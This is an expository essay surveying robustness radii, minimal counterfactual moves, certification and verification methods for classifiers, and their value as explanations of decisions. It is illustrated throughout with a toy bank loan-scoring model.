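Ties don't occur if the region people want to reach is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the minimal move then changes continuously with the input. The region on one side of a boundary can be convex when the region on the other side is not. If the second bank required both a high income and a low debt, its approval region would be convex and every refused applicant would have exactly one minimal move. But an approved applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 could lose the loan in two equally short ways, by earning 10 less or owing 10 more. The original bank's regions are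 both half-planes, which are convex, so none of its applicants has a tie.

Other explanation methods that give one direction of change per input can't avoid the difficulty either. Fokkema and colleagues call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever the person can make a change that brings a good enough result, it points towards such a change. They prove that for some continuous models no method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. For example, suppose the rule gives label 1 from 4 to 10, and someone wants to get out of this range but can move by at most 4. From 5 they can only get out to the left, and from 9 only to the right. A continuous method that gives a negative answer at 5 and a positive one at 9 has to give zero somewhere in between. There the person would get no direction, although they could get out.

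Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity rather than accept advice that doesn't work. They suggest reporting a set of useful directions instead of one. The second bank could tell the applicant on the axis that either 10 more income or 10 less debt would be enough. But reporting only exact ties wouldn't help the applicant with an income of 40.1, so the bank would also have to include moves slightly longer than the minimal one. They also suggest explaining the decision with more abstract features, in which the model is linear. For the disc, "distance from the centre" is such a feature. An input at the centre then needs to increase this distance by 10, which is true but doesn't specify a direction.

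### Classifiers whose score is the distance

If a model's score were the distance to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other, one could read off the radius immediately. *The Signed Distance Function* proposes such a score for binary classification, for example to separate test values that indicate a disease from those that don't. The example bank only has to divide its formula by 5:

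score = 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt − 4.

The refused applicant now scores −4, so her radius is 4. The gradient of the score is (0.6, −0.8), and the minimal move is minus the score times the gradient, or 4 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.4, −3.2).

In *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues call these models signed distance classifiers and extend the definition to more than two labels. The difference between any two labels' scores must equal the signed distance to the boundary between them. The radius is then the gap between the two highest scores, and the minimal move is minus this gap times the gap's gradient. Because every gap is a distance, the nearest boundary is always the one with the second-highest-scoring label, which may not be the case in an ordinary linear model.

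Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that any two-label classifier can in principle have such a score, under a mild condition on the regions. They also trained a network to reproduce the signed distance to a very jagged boundary, the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake. An attacker who knows the gradient needs only one step to reach the boundary of such a classifier. They don't regard this as a weakness, since it may make the model easier to interpret. The attacker's step is also the applicant's explanation.

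Building one for a complex task is difficult. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues point out that a score that is smooth on the whole space and has a gradient of length 1 everywhere must be linear. The signed distance to a circle can be non-linear only because it isn't smooth at the centre, where the minimal move is not unique. Their networks therefore have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, except at creases where the score isn't smooth. The usual activation function, ReLU, has a slope of 0 for negative numbers, so the networks use alternatives such as the absolute value, whose slope is 1 or −1.

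Even a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere doesn't guarantee that the score is the distance to the boundary. Consider a score on the number line that equals x up to x = 2, falls to 1 at x = 3, and rises from there on. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the two corners, and the only boundary point is 0. At 3 the score is 1, but the distance to the boundary is 3. At 2.9 the score is 1.1 and the slope is −1, so the formula gives a move of +1.1, which leads away from the boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues prove that score and distance agree near the boundary if the score is smooth there and has a gradient of length 1. Farther away, a score that changes no faster than its input gives only a certified radius. Brau and colleagues note in their tutorial that this radius is too low wherever the score grows more slowly than the distance.

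In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to detecting anomalies such as bank fraud. Their network learns the signed distance to the edge of the normal data and uses it as a score for how normal a case is. If the network were perfectly trained, a single step equal to minus the score times the gradient would reach the edge. Training is never quite perfect, so they correct for the actual length of the gradient and take several small steps.

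### Moves towards a chosen label

When a classifier has more than two labels, the minimal move leads to whichever other region is nearest, and this may not be the one a person cares about. A targeted move towards a label j is a change that takes x to a point with label j, or to a point that has inputs with label j arbitrarily close to it. The length of the shortest one is

sⱼ(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) = j }.

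In a finite-dimensional space, a shortest targeted move exists for every label that the classifier uses, by the same compactness argument as before. The robustness radius is the smallest sⱼ(x) among the labels that x doesn't have. Szegedy and colleagues were looking for a targeted move when they searched for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label.

Suppose the example bank returns to its original scores and again refers those between −5 and 5 to a loan officer. The refused applicant, at −20, needs 15 more points to reach the boundary with "referred", so her minimal move is now (1.8, −2.4), with length 3. To reach "approved" she needs 25 more points, so her shortest targeted move is (3, −4), with length 5. This move crosses the referral region. A targeted move can therefore change the decision partway, which an ordinary minimal move never does.

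She learns from (1.8, −2.4) what kept her application from getting any other outcome, and from (3, −4) what kept it from being approved. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) extends feature-based explanations in a similar way, by looking for the set of features that would move a prediction to a chosen class.

Computing a targeted move takes more care than computing the radius. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) find the nearest point where each rival label ties with the current one, and take the smallest of these distances as the radius. They prove that it doesn't matter if a third label scores higher at some of these points, because that label must already have tied with the current one at a nearer point.

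This shortcut can give the wrong answer for a targeted move. Let S be the bank's original score, and let the three-way model give "refused" a score of −S, "approved" a score of S, and "referred" a constant score of 5. The decisions are the same as above. "Refused" and "approved" tie at S = 0, and the applicant can reach that tie with a move of length 4. But "referred" has the highest score there, so her application would go to the loan officer, and approval would be another 1 thousand away.

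## Finding the radius and the move in real models

Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no formula for the radius as simple as the example bank's, so people usually work with bounds on s(x). If an input at distance u from x has a different label, s(x) is at most u. If someone proves that the label stays the same throughout the ball of radius r around x, s(x) is at least r, and r is called a certified radius.

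Upper and lower bounds on the radius also show how close a move is to the minimal length. If a change of length 5 alters the decision and 4 is a certified radius, the change is at most 25% longer than the minimal move, even if nobody finds the minimal move.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Much of the research is on networks whose neurons use ReLU, the function max(0, t). Each of these neurons is either on, passing its input along unchanged, or off, giving 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the scores are linear functions of the input, and standard software quickly finds the nearest tie between two labels. The full problem is hard because there are so many patterns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, test their method on a digit-recognition network with hidden layers of 64 and 32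 neurons. Those 96 neurons have 2⁹⁶ possible patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸, although many of them can't occur near a given image.

Brau and colleagues recount that Katz and co-workers proved that deciding whether a ball around an input contains one with a different label is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A method that could decide this quickly for every such network and every ball would also quickly solve a large class of other hard problems.

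A ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle in which several statements, each of a form like "A or B or not C", must all be true at once. Each variable gets its own feature, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)) is then 1 if this statement is true and 0 if it is false. Because features can also take values between 0 and 1, the network adds a term 2 × |A − ½| for each variable, which two ReLUs can compute. This term is 1 when the feature is 0 or 1, and less than 1 anywhere in between. The network gives the label "solved" when the sum of all the terms is at least the number of statements plus the number of variables. At the input where every feature is ½, the L∞ radius is exactly ½ if the puzzle has a solution and larger if it has none. A fast method for computing radii would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly.

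The theorem is about the hardest cases, and the radius can be much easier to find for a particular network. For many purposes, good upper and lower bounds on the radius are enough.

### Following the gradient

Close to x, a smooth score g behaves almost like a linear one with its gradient as the weights, so the L2 formula for linear classifiers gives an estimate:

s(x) ≈ |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂.

(For the L∞ norm, the L1 length of the gradient goes in the denominator.)

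Take the score g(x) = x² − 4, with one label where it is negative and another where it isn't. At x = 1 the score is −3 and the slope is 2, so the estimated radius is 3/2 = 1.5. The nearest boundary point is 2, so the true radius is 1. The estimate is too high because the curve gets steeper on the way to 2. At x = 3 the estimate is 5/6, which is too low, since the true radius is again 1. At x = 0.1 the estimate is almost 20, about ten times the true radius of 1.9, and at x = 0 the slope is zero, so there is no estimate. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the radius.

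Repeating the step improves the estimate. Starting from 1, it leads to 2.5, then to 2.05 and then to about 2.0006. All three points have the other label, so their distances from 1, which are 1.5, 1.05 and about 1.0006, are upper bounds on the radius. DeepFool, whose formula for linear classifiers gave the applicant's minimal move, repeats a step of this kind on neural networks until the label changes. With several features, the result is usually not the nearest boundary point to x, because each new step is the shortest one from the current point, not from x.

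Later methods directly minimise the length of the whole change. A typical one sets a radius and moves the input, within a ball of that radius around the original, in the direction that most favours a rival label. If the label changes, the method reduces the radius; otherwise it increases it. It keeps the shortest successful change. The search can still settle on a part of the boundary that is only locally nearest, so people restart it from random points or target different labels in turn.

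Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared seven of these methods on 30 image classifiers built to resist small changes, using 1,000 images for each classifier and norm. For each image, they recorded the shortest distance any method found. They then looked for combinations of methods that come close to these distances within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network. The best combination for L1 relied mostly on restarts of one method, while the best for L2 used three methods. They tested the combinations on 13 other classifiers. The largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks, on all 13 for L1, on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L∞.

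Someone who wants the shortest move for one input should therefore run several methods and keep the shortest move they find. They still won't know how close it is to the minimal move. The distances that Scionis and colleagues compare against are also upper bounds, and only a lower bound for the same image could show how much shorter the minimal move might be.

### Searching with queries alone

A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, and an outsider may only be able to submit inputs and read the labels. Even then, two inputs with different labels are enough to find a boundary point. A bisection search repeatedly halves the line between them, each time keeping the half whose ends have different labels. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) applies this search to many random pairs from a dataset and returns the boundary point nearest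 to the person in question. On four datasets, it reports L2 distances 5% to 50% shorter than those from two well-known packages, DiCE and Alibi.

The quality of the bound depends on which pairs the search uses. Suppose the search at the example bank pairs the refused applicant with an approved one who has an income of 50 and a debt of 30. The line between them crosses the boundary 6.7 away from her. With an approved applicant who has an income of 60 and a debt of 10, the crossing is only 4.04 away, 1% more than her true radius of 4. That second move, about (2.86, −2.86), changes her income and debt by equal amounts, while the minimal move, (2.4, −3.2), changes her debt by a third more than her income. The 1% error in length comes with a sideways error of 14% of the radius, so the radius is much easier to estimate accurately than the move.

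Growing Spheres needs no dataset. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed it for people who know what a model's features mean but nothing about the model or its training data. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw n random points in a ball of radius η around x.
2. If any of them has another label, halve η and draw again, until none does.
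3. Search the layer between η and 2η, then the layer between 2η and 3η, and so on, with n new points each time, until a point with another label turns up. Take the nearest such point.
4. Set its features back to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and stop before the label reverts.

The last step is meant to simplify the explanation. Laugel and colleagues want to minimize the L2 length of the change plus a penalty for each changed feature. Undoing part of a change always shortens it, so the step also lowers the upper bound.

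One test of the algorithm used a random forest that predicts from 58 features whether an online article will get more than 1,400 shares, with η = 0.001 and n = 10,000. For an article about the White House recruiting programmers, which the forest classed as unpopular, the result involved only two features. The least shared of the articles it linked to would have needed 2,016 more shares, and an average measuring the popularity of the article's keywords would have had to rise by 913.

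Random sampling is poor at finding a nearest point when there are many features, for the same reason that random noise rarely changes a decision. In an image with 784 pixels and a flat boundary, a layer of 10,000 points must have a radius of about 7.5 times s(x) before it contains, on average, one point with the other label. Sampling many thin layers may find one at a smaller radius, and step 4 can remove some of the excess distance. But finding no other labels in the inner layers doesn't prove that none exist there, so the method gives no lower bound.

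### Certified radii from Lipschitz constants

A lower bound on the radius has to cover every input in a ball, including untested ones. One way to get such a bound is to use a limit on how fast the score can change. A score has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length r never alters it by more than L × r. The example bank's score has L = 5, so the refused applicant, who is 20 points short, has a certified radius of 20/5 = 4, the same as her true radius. If we knew only that L is at most 10, we could certify a radius of only 20/10 = 2, which is a correct lower bound but half the true radius.

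For a network with one score per label, Brau and colleagues give the certificate in the L2 norm as

(score of the chosen label − highest rival score) / (√2 × L).

The constant L limits how far the whole list of scores can move. The gap between two scores can shrink by up to √2 times that distance, which happens when the higher score falls and the lower one rises by the same amount.

Nearly every network built from standard layers has some constant, but a good value for it is hard to find. A quick method is to multiply the constants of the layers. We can write the bank's model as two layers, where the first computes 3 × income and 4 × debt and the second subtracts the debt term from the income term. Their constants are 4 and √2, so the product is about 5.66, while the model's true constant is 5. The product is too large because the first layer stretches debt the most, while the second responds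 equally to both terms. Using it lowers the certified radius from 4 to about 3.5. If ten such layers each added the same 13%, the product would be about 3.4 times too large, and the certified radius would shrink by the same factor.

Designers avoid this problem by building networks from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1 and training them to produce large gaps between scores. A single run of such a network gives both the label and a certified radius. For an ideal signed distance classifier, the certified radius is s(x). This approach doesn't help a person whose bank already uses an ordinary network.

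For ordinary networks, a program can compute limits on every neuron's value over the whole ball, layer by layer. If the chosen label still has the highest score in the worst case these limits allow, the label can't change within the ball. The limits are loose because they don't fully capture how values depend on each other. If a neuron's value a is anywhere between 0 and 1, a program that tracks only ranges will put a − a between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. CROWN, a popular method, reduces the problem by keeping linear formulas instead of plain ranges. It takes milliseconds on small networks, but its limits also get looser as the ball grows. In tests on ten images of digits, *E-Globe* (2026) found that the error in CROWN's worst-case gap between scores grew more than eightyfold when the L∞ radius went from 0.01 to 0.1. Fast proofs therefore tend to work for small balls and fail well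 before the true radius.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but it replaces that classifier with a new one. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. If the original gives this label with a probability p above ½, the smoothed classifier's L2 radius at x is at least

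σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. At distance s from the boundary, the noise leaves the label unchanged with probability p = Φ(s/σ), so s = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). If the bank adds noise with σ = 5 thousand to both of the refused applicant's figures, the model still refuses her in about 79% of cases, and the formula gives a radius of 5 × 0.8 = 4 thousand. A flat boundary is also the worst case, because no other region that starts with the same probability can lose more of it when the centre of the noise moves by the same distance.

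Because p has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee is probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the certified radius is about 3.81σ, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about 55%.

A more basic difficulty for explaining a decision is that the certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier and guarantees nothing about s(x) for the original. If a bank decides with the original model and smooths it only to explain a refusal, it is explaining the smoothed model's decision instead of its own.

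### Closing the gap by bisection

A complete verifier takes a ball and either proves that the label is constant on it or produces a counterexample. Given enough time, it can find s(x) to any precision. For the refused applicant, the L∞ radius is between 2 and 3. At 2.5 the best score in the ball is −2.5, so every point in it is refused and the lower bound rises to 2.5. At 2.75 the best score is −0.75, so the lower bound rises to 2.75. At 2.875 the best score is 0.125, an approval, so the radius is between 2.75 and 2.875. Each check halves the interval, so ten checks reduce an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001. The last counterexample is also a move, and it is longer than the minimal one by at most the width of the final interval.

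For a ReLU network, most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first tries a proof that takes little compute. If that fails, it picks a neuron that could be on or off within the ball and treats the two cases separately, which tightens the bounds in each. It discards every case in which it can rule out all other labels and splits the rest further. In the worst case, it must check every on/off pattern of the neurons.

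Bisection normally repeats the verification from scratch at each radius. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse some results from earlier checks. When their program finds that a combination of on and off neurons can't lead to another label within a ball, it records the combination as a conflict. A smaller ball around the same input contains no new inputs, so the program can skip that combination in later checks at smaller radii, but not at larger ones.

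They tested this on 1,000 images of digits and a network with two layers of 256 neurons, computing each radius to within 0.001 where possible. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of radii found within the time limit from 160 to 185. This is a useful gain, but even for this very small network, more than 800 of the 1,000 radii were still not known to the required precision. In those cases the procedure returns the best lower and upper bounds it has found.

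Counting changed pixels instead of measuring their changes requires a different search, because a proof has to cover every set of pixels that could change. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) groups these sets so that one proof can cover many, and splits a group only when its proof fails. On 13 small image networks, the program proved that no change to five pixels could alter the label in 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones, taking 75 and 151 seconds on average. The best earlier program proved this for 42.5% and 61.4%.

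### How large the networks are

The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows what sizes of network people try to verify. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that year's networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 input values, and some of its tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. Several other image classifiers had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and verifiers had 100 seconds for each image. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any verifier solved its tasks.

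A typical robustness task in the competition is also a single check at a fixed radius, so finding s(x) would take several checks. Many of the image tasks are harder than average because their designers removed the cases that a simple method could settle.

The number of features can matter more than the number of neurons. Li and colleagues prove that, for networks with few layers and a fixed number of features, their algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with network size. But the polynomial's degree rises with the number of features, so the result is encouraging for a loan model with two features and of little use for an image classifier.

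### Trees and polynomials

Some models have boundaries with enough structure for other exact methods. In a decision tree, every leaf corresponds to a box of inputs. The shortest way into a box is to move each feature that is outside the box's range just far enough to enter it, and leave the rest unchanged. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute this distance for every leaf with another label and take the smallest, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Suppose a tree approves anyone with an income above 45, and anyone else with a debt of at most 22. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 is 5 away from one approval box and 8 away from the other. Her radius is 5, and her minimal move is to earn 5 thousand more.

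Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, which makes the problem NP-complete again. An input selects one leaf from each tree, so 200 trees of 8 leaves each give more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Most are impossible because no input lies in all of the leaves' boxes. Chen and colleagues use the fact that if every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a point. With two features, this reduces the bound on the number of combinations to roughly 10 million. With fifty features, the bound is still too large to be practical, so they join the trees in small groups and work out the most that each group could contribute to another label. This gives a lower bound that improves as the groups grow. On a digit-recognition model with 200 trees, this method took 12.6 seconds per image and proved that the model classified 78% of the test images correctly throughout an L∞ ball of radius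 0.2. An exact solver took around 10 minutes per image.

If a network's activation function is a power such as t² instead of ReLU, its scores are polynomials and its boundary is an algebraic surface. Alexandr and colleagues find the L2 radius by finding the point z on this surface nearest to the input x. At z, the two labels have equal scores, and the line from x to z meets the surface at a right angle. With n features, these conditions give n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. Homotopy continuation, a numerical technique, solves them by starting from a simpler system with known solutions, gradually deforming it into this one, and following every solution along the way. The program then discards the solutions that involve complex numbers and keeps the one nearest to x from the rest.

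For the score x² − 4 at x = 1, this method gives the candidates 2 and −2, at distances 1 and 3. A circle also gives two candidates, one on the near side and one on the far side. A gradient search could stop at the far one, while the method compares both. But a general ellipse has four solutions, counting complex ones, and the standard upper limit on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Alexandr and colleagues use the number of solutions to measure how hard a network is to verify.

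### Proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs behind these lower bounds usually assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its intermediate results to a fixed number of binary digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a method can correctly bound the exact network's output and still fail to bound the deployed network's output. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format has no room for the last digit of 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision the result is 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so a deployed network can give different outputs for the same input.

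In an extreme case, this makes a certified radius worthless. Imagine a model that approves an application if 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5 is at least 0, whatever the application contains. The ideal model scores everyone 0.5 and approves them all, so its radius is infinite. In single precision, the score is −0.5 and the bank refuses everyone. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would still describe the ideal model. Szász and colleagues know of no method whose proofs hold when the order of operations varies. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as a possible solution.

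In ordinary networks, rounding errors are usually small and matter mostly where two scores nearly tie, which is where a minimal sensitive move always ends. The verification competition has had the same problem with counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a task's rules by a tiny margin, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within the permitted region and ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output missed its target by no more than 0.0001, the program still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against another program's proof. The organizers acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the calculation.

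Upper bounds are easier to check. The bank can extend the applicant's move slightly past the boundary, as DeepFool does, and run its deployed model on the result. If the model approves that application, the move works, even if the ideal network would have rejected it. A certified radius can't be checked this simply, because the bank would have to run the model on every input in the ball.

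## What the radius and the move explain about a prediction

Suppose the refused applicant asks the bank why it turned her down. Her radius in the L2 norm is 4, so the bank can answer that it refuses everyone whose income and debt are less than 4 thousand from hers in that norm. This places her in a group of similar people whom the bank treats alike. Her minimal sensitive move is (2.4, −3.2), so the bank can also answer that it would have accepted her if she had earned 2.4 thousand more and owed 3.2 thousand less. This answer compares her with the nearest person the bank treats differently.

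### Explaining a decision by its neighbourhood

In Mullins's account, one can explain an input's label by naming a simply defined region that contains the input and has that label throughout. Without the requirement of simplicity, a list of people the bank happened to refuse would explain the applicant's refusal if it included her. His regions are open balls, which he calls anchors. A larger ball covers more cases with the same reason, so he measures the strength of the reason by the ball's radius. The coverage at x is the supremum of the radii of all anchors that contain x.

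The ball doesn't have to be centred on x, so the coverage can be much larger than s(x), though never smaller. For the classifier that gives label 1 inside a circle of radius 10, an input 7 from the centre has a robustness radius of 3 but a coverage of 10, because the whole disc is a ball that contains it. At the example bank, a ball of radius 104 centred 100 behind the applicant, directly away from the line, contains her and no approvals. Balls centred farther back can be larger, and there is no limit to their size, so her coverage is infinite, provided that any two numbers count as an application.

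Mullins proves that, among classifiers with at least two labels, only the two-label linear ones have infinite coverage at every input off the boundary. On the boundary itself, the coverage is 0. Ever larger balls containing x together cover a half-space with x on its edge, so each label's region contains a half-space. Two half-spaces that don't overlap have parallel edges and leave no room for a third, so there are only two labels. Applying the same argument near the edge of each region shows that both regions are half-spaces, separated by a flat boundary. A curved boundary limits the size of the balls on at least one side, as the circle does for inputs inside it.

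He concludes that linear classifiers are the most explainable, which agrees with most people's intuition. But the theorem also shows a weakness of coverage for explaining a single decision. An applicant with the same debt and an income of 46 is only 0.4 from the line, yet her coverage is also infinite. Unlike coverage, the radius distinguishes her near miss from a firmer refusal.

Coverage is better than the radius at detecting flukes. Mullins describes a decision tree that has learned an accident of its training data and labels a small patch of inputs on that basis. Both the coverage and the radius are small there. But the radius is also small near a sensible boundary, so an applicant who knows only that her radius is small can't tell whether she is in such a patch or near a sensible boundary.

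### Explaining a decision by contrast

Wachter and colleagues adapted their proposal from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. In their version, if S would not have believed p had q been false, then q explains why S believes p. Here S is the bank's model, p is its verdict on the applicant, and q is a fact about her finances. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. With two labels, this counterfactual is the minimal sensitive move plus any further change needed to cross the boundary.

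*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) argues from research on how people explain things to each other that someone who asks why something happened wants to know why it happened instead of something else, prefers a selection of causes to a complete list, and expects a conversation. The move provides a contrast with approval and selects one change out of infinitely many. But it doesn't provide a conversation, so if the applicant asks whether owing less would have been enough on its own, the bank has to work out another number.

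White and d'Avila Garcez (2020) raise a related objection in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation must answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Answering them requires a generalization that relates changes in the conditions to changes in the outcome, and a single counterfactual at the boundary doesn't contain one. In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000 and would have got his loan if he had earned $35,000. He still can't tell why the model put his probability of default at 0.75, or whether, say, his years of employment count only while his salary is below $34,000.

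The radius meets part of Woodward's account of explanation, because it is a generalization about every shorter change. But none of those changes flips the label, and Woodward's account also requires the ones that do. White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, therefore adds an equation. It finds the smallest change in each feature that would flip the label on its own, fits a regression to about 200 artificial inputs near x and the boundary, and checks how well the equation predicts those changes. In the bank example, either 5 thousand less debt or about 6.7 thousand more income would flip the label. An equation that predicted 5.5 thousand less debt would be off by 0.5 thousand. In five case studies, CLEAR's equations had on average over 40% higher fidelity than LIME's. A perfect equation for the bank would give the same boundary as its scoring formula, so the applicant would learn the general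 rule as well as her own case.

### The argument and its premises

The claim that the radius and the move together explain a label rests on three premises:

1. To explain a label is to give the differences in the input on which it depends.
2. The smallest difference that changes the label is the most informative one.
3. The metric ranks differences as the person asking would rank them.

If all three are true, the move is the best single answer to the applicant's question, and the radius shows that no smaller difference would have changed the outcome.

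### Same decisions, different workings

The radius and the move depend only on the decision regions, so they would be the same at another bank whose huge neural network made exactly the same decisions as the example bank. Any applicant would get the same decision from both banks, so every question about what she could have changed has the same answer at each. An engineer who has to repair the network would still need an explanation that distinguishes the two mechanisms.

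Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that leave out a system's inner workings, at least for judging whether a decision was justified. People explain a lenient sentence by the judge's belief that the offender was remorseful, without describing the judge's brain. Zerilli thinks an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it tracks the system's behaviour and has roughly the form of these everyday reasons. The radius and the move track the behaviour near the applicant, but they don't have the form of a reason until someone adds, for example, that the bank takes high debt as a sign that she won't repay. She can't infer that from either quantity.

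A large radius shows that a decision is stable but not why, so it may not satisfy even someone who cares only about behaviour. Suppose one applicant has an income of 20 and a debt of 60, and another has no income and a debt of 45. Both score −200, so both have a radius of 40 and a minimal move of (24, −32). Most people would say that the bank refused the first mainly for her debts and the second mainly for her lack of income. The move can't reflect this difference, because for a linear classifier it points in the same direction for every refused applicant.

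SHAP, a popular method that divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, does distinguish the two applicants. For models that add up one term per feature, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a feature's SHAP value as its term minus the average of that term. If applicants on average earn 50 and owe 30, the indebted applicant gets −90 points for income and −120 for debt, while the applicant without an income gets −150 and −60. SHAP compares each applicant with the average applicant, whereas the move compares her with the nearest approval. So the premise about dependence suits the question "what would have changed the decision?" but is too narrow for "what was unusual about my application?"

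### Mistaken decisions

The radius and the move do not depend on whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, so they explain a mistaken refusal just as well as a correct one. Mullins accepts that coverage, similarly, does not show whether a classifier has learned correctly.

This is an advantage for contesting a decision, though it would be a defect if an explanation had to justify the decision. Suppose the bank recorded the applicant's debt as 30 when it was really 27. Correcting the record can't change the outcome, because the error of 3 is smaller than her radius of 4. If her real debt was 24, the error is 6, so the radius doesn't rule out a different outcome. In fact, with the right figure she would have scored 4 and got the loan.

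A move can also reveal that a prediction depends on a feature it shouldn't. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would bring the predicted grade to the average. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, the changes for black students always included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race.

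The reverse inference fails, as they point out, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the same network used it. The minimal move can mislead in the same way. The decision tree described earlier approves anyone with an income above 45, and anyone else with a debt of at most 22. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, the minimal move changes only income, but she would also have got the loan if she had owed 8 thousand less.

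### Is the smallest difference the most informative?

Günther and colleagues give a formal reason to prefer the nearest counterfactual. They imagine someone who knows what type of model the bank uses and what it decided in her case. An explanation is informative if it can narrow down which combinations of decisions the model might make on a random sample of other cases. They prove that a counterfactual chosen only because it has the other label is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function or an arbitrarily deep decision tree, since such a model can fit the one known point and do anything elsewhere. Collecting any finite number of these counterfactuals for different people doesn't help either.

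The nearest counterfactual is informative even for these flexible models, because every input closer to the applicant must share her label. Its distance from her is therefore her radius. The programs people use in practice usually return a point that is close but not provably the closest, so they don't guarantee that all closer inputs share her label. A certified radius provides that guarantee for inputs within it. If the bank gives the applicant a move of length 5 and proves a radius of 3, she knows the decision for everyone less than 3 from her, even though neither number is the exact distance to the nearest counterfactual.

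This is a good argument for reporting the two quantities together, but it doesn't show that the smallest difference is the *most* informative. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement that an explanation either meets or doesn't. Someone who wants to reapply may also learn more from a longer move. The minimal move takes the applicant to an income of 42.4 and a debt of 26.8. This point is on the boundary, where the radius is 0, so she would lose the loan again if she owed slightly more. The move (3, −4) is 1 thousand longer and takes her to a point with a radius of 1. Her minimal move also doesn't work for every similar applicant. Someone with her original income and a debt of 31 would end up 4 points short after making the same change.

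In their later work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues ask the bank to state how far its advice extends. They prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a box around it in which the favourable decision holds. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to save 100 marks. According to the card, the advice remains valid as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. The card also specifies that the same refusal and advice apply to people under 26.5 who have no checking account and have saved less than 100 marks. A robustness radius around the applicant would replace only part of this information, since it doesn't describe the area around the counterfactual.

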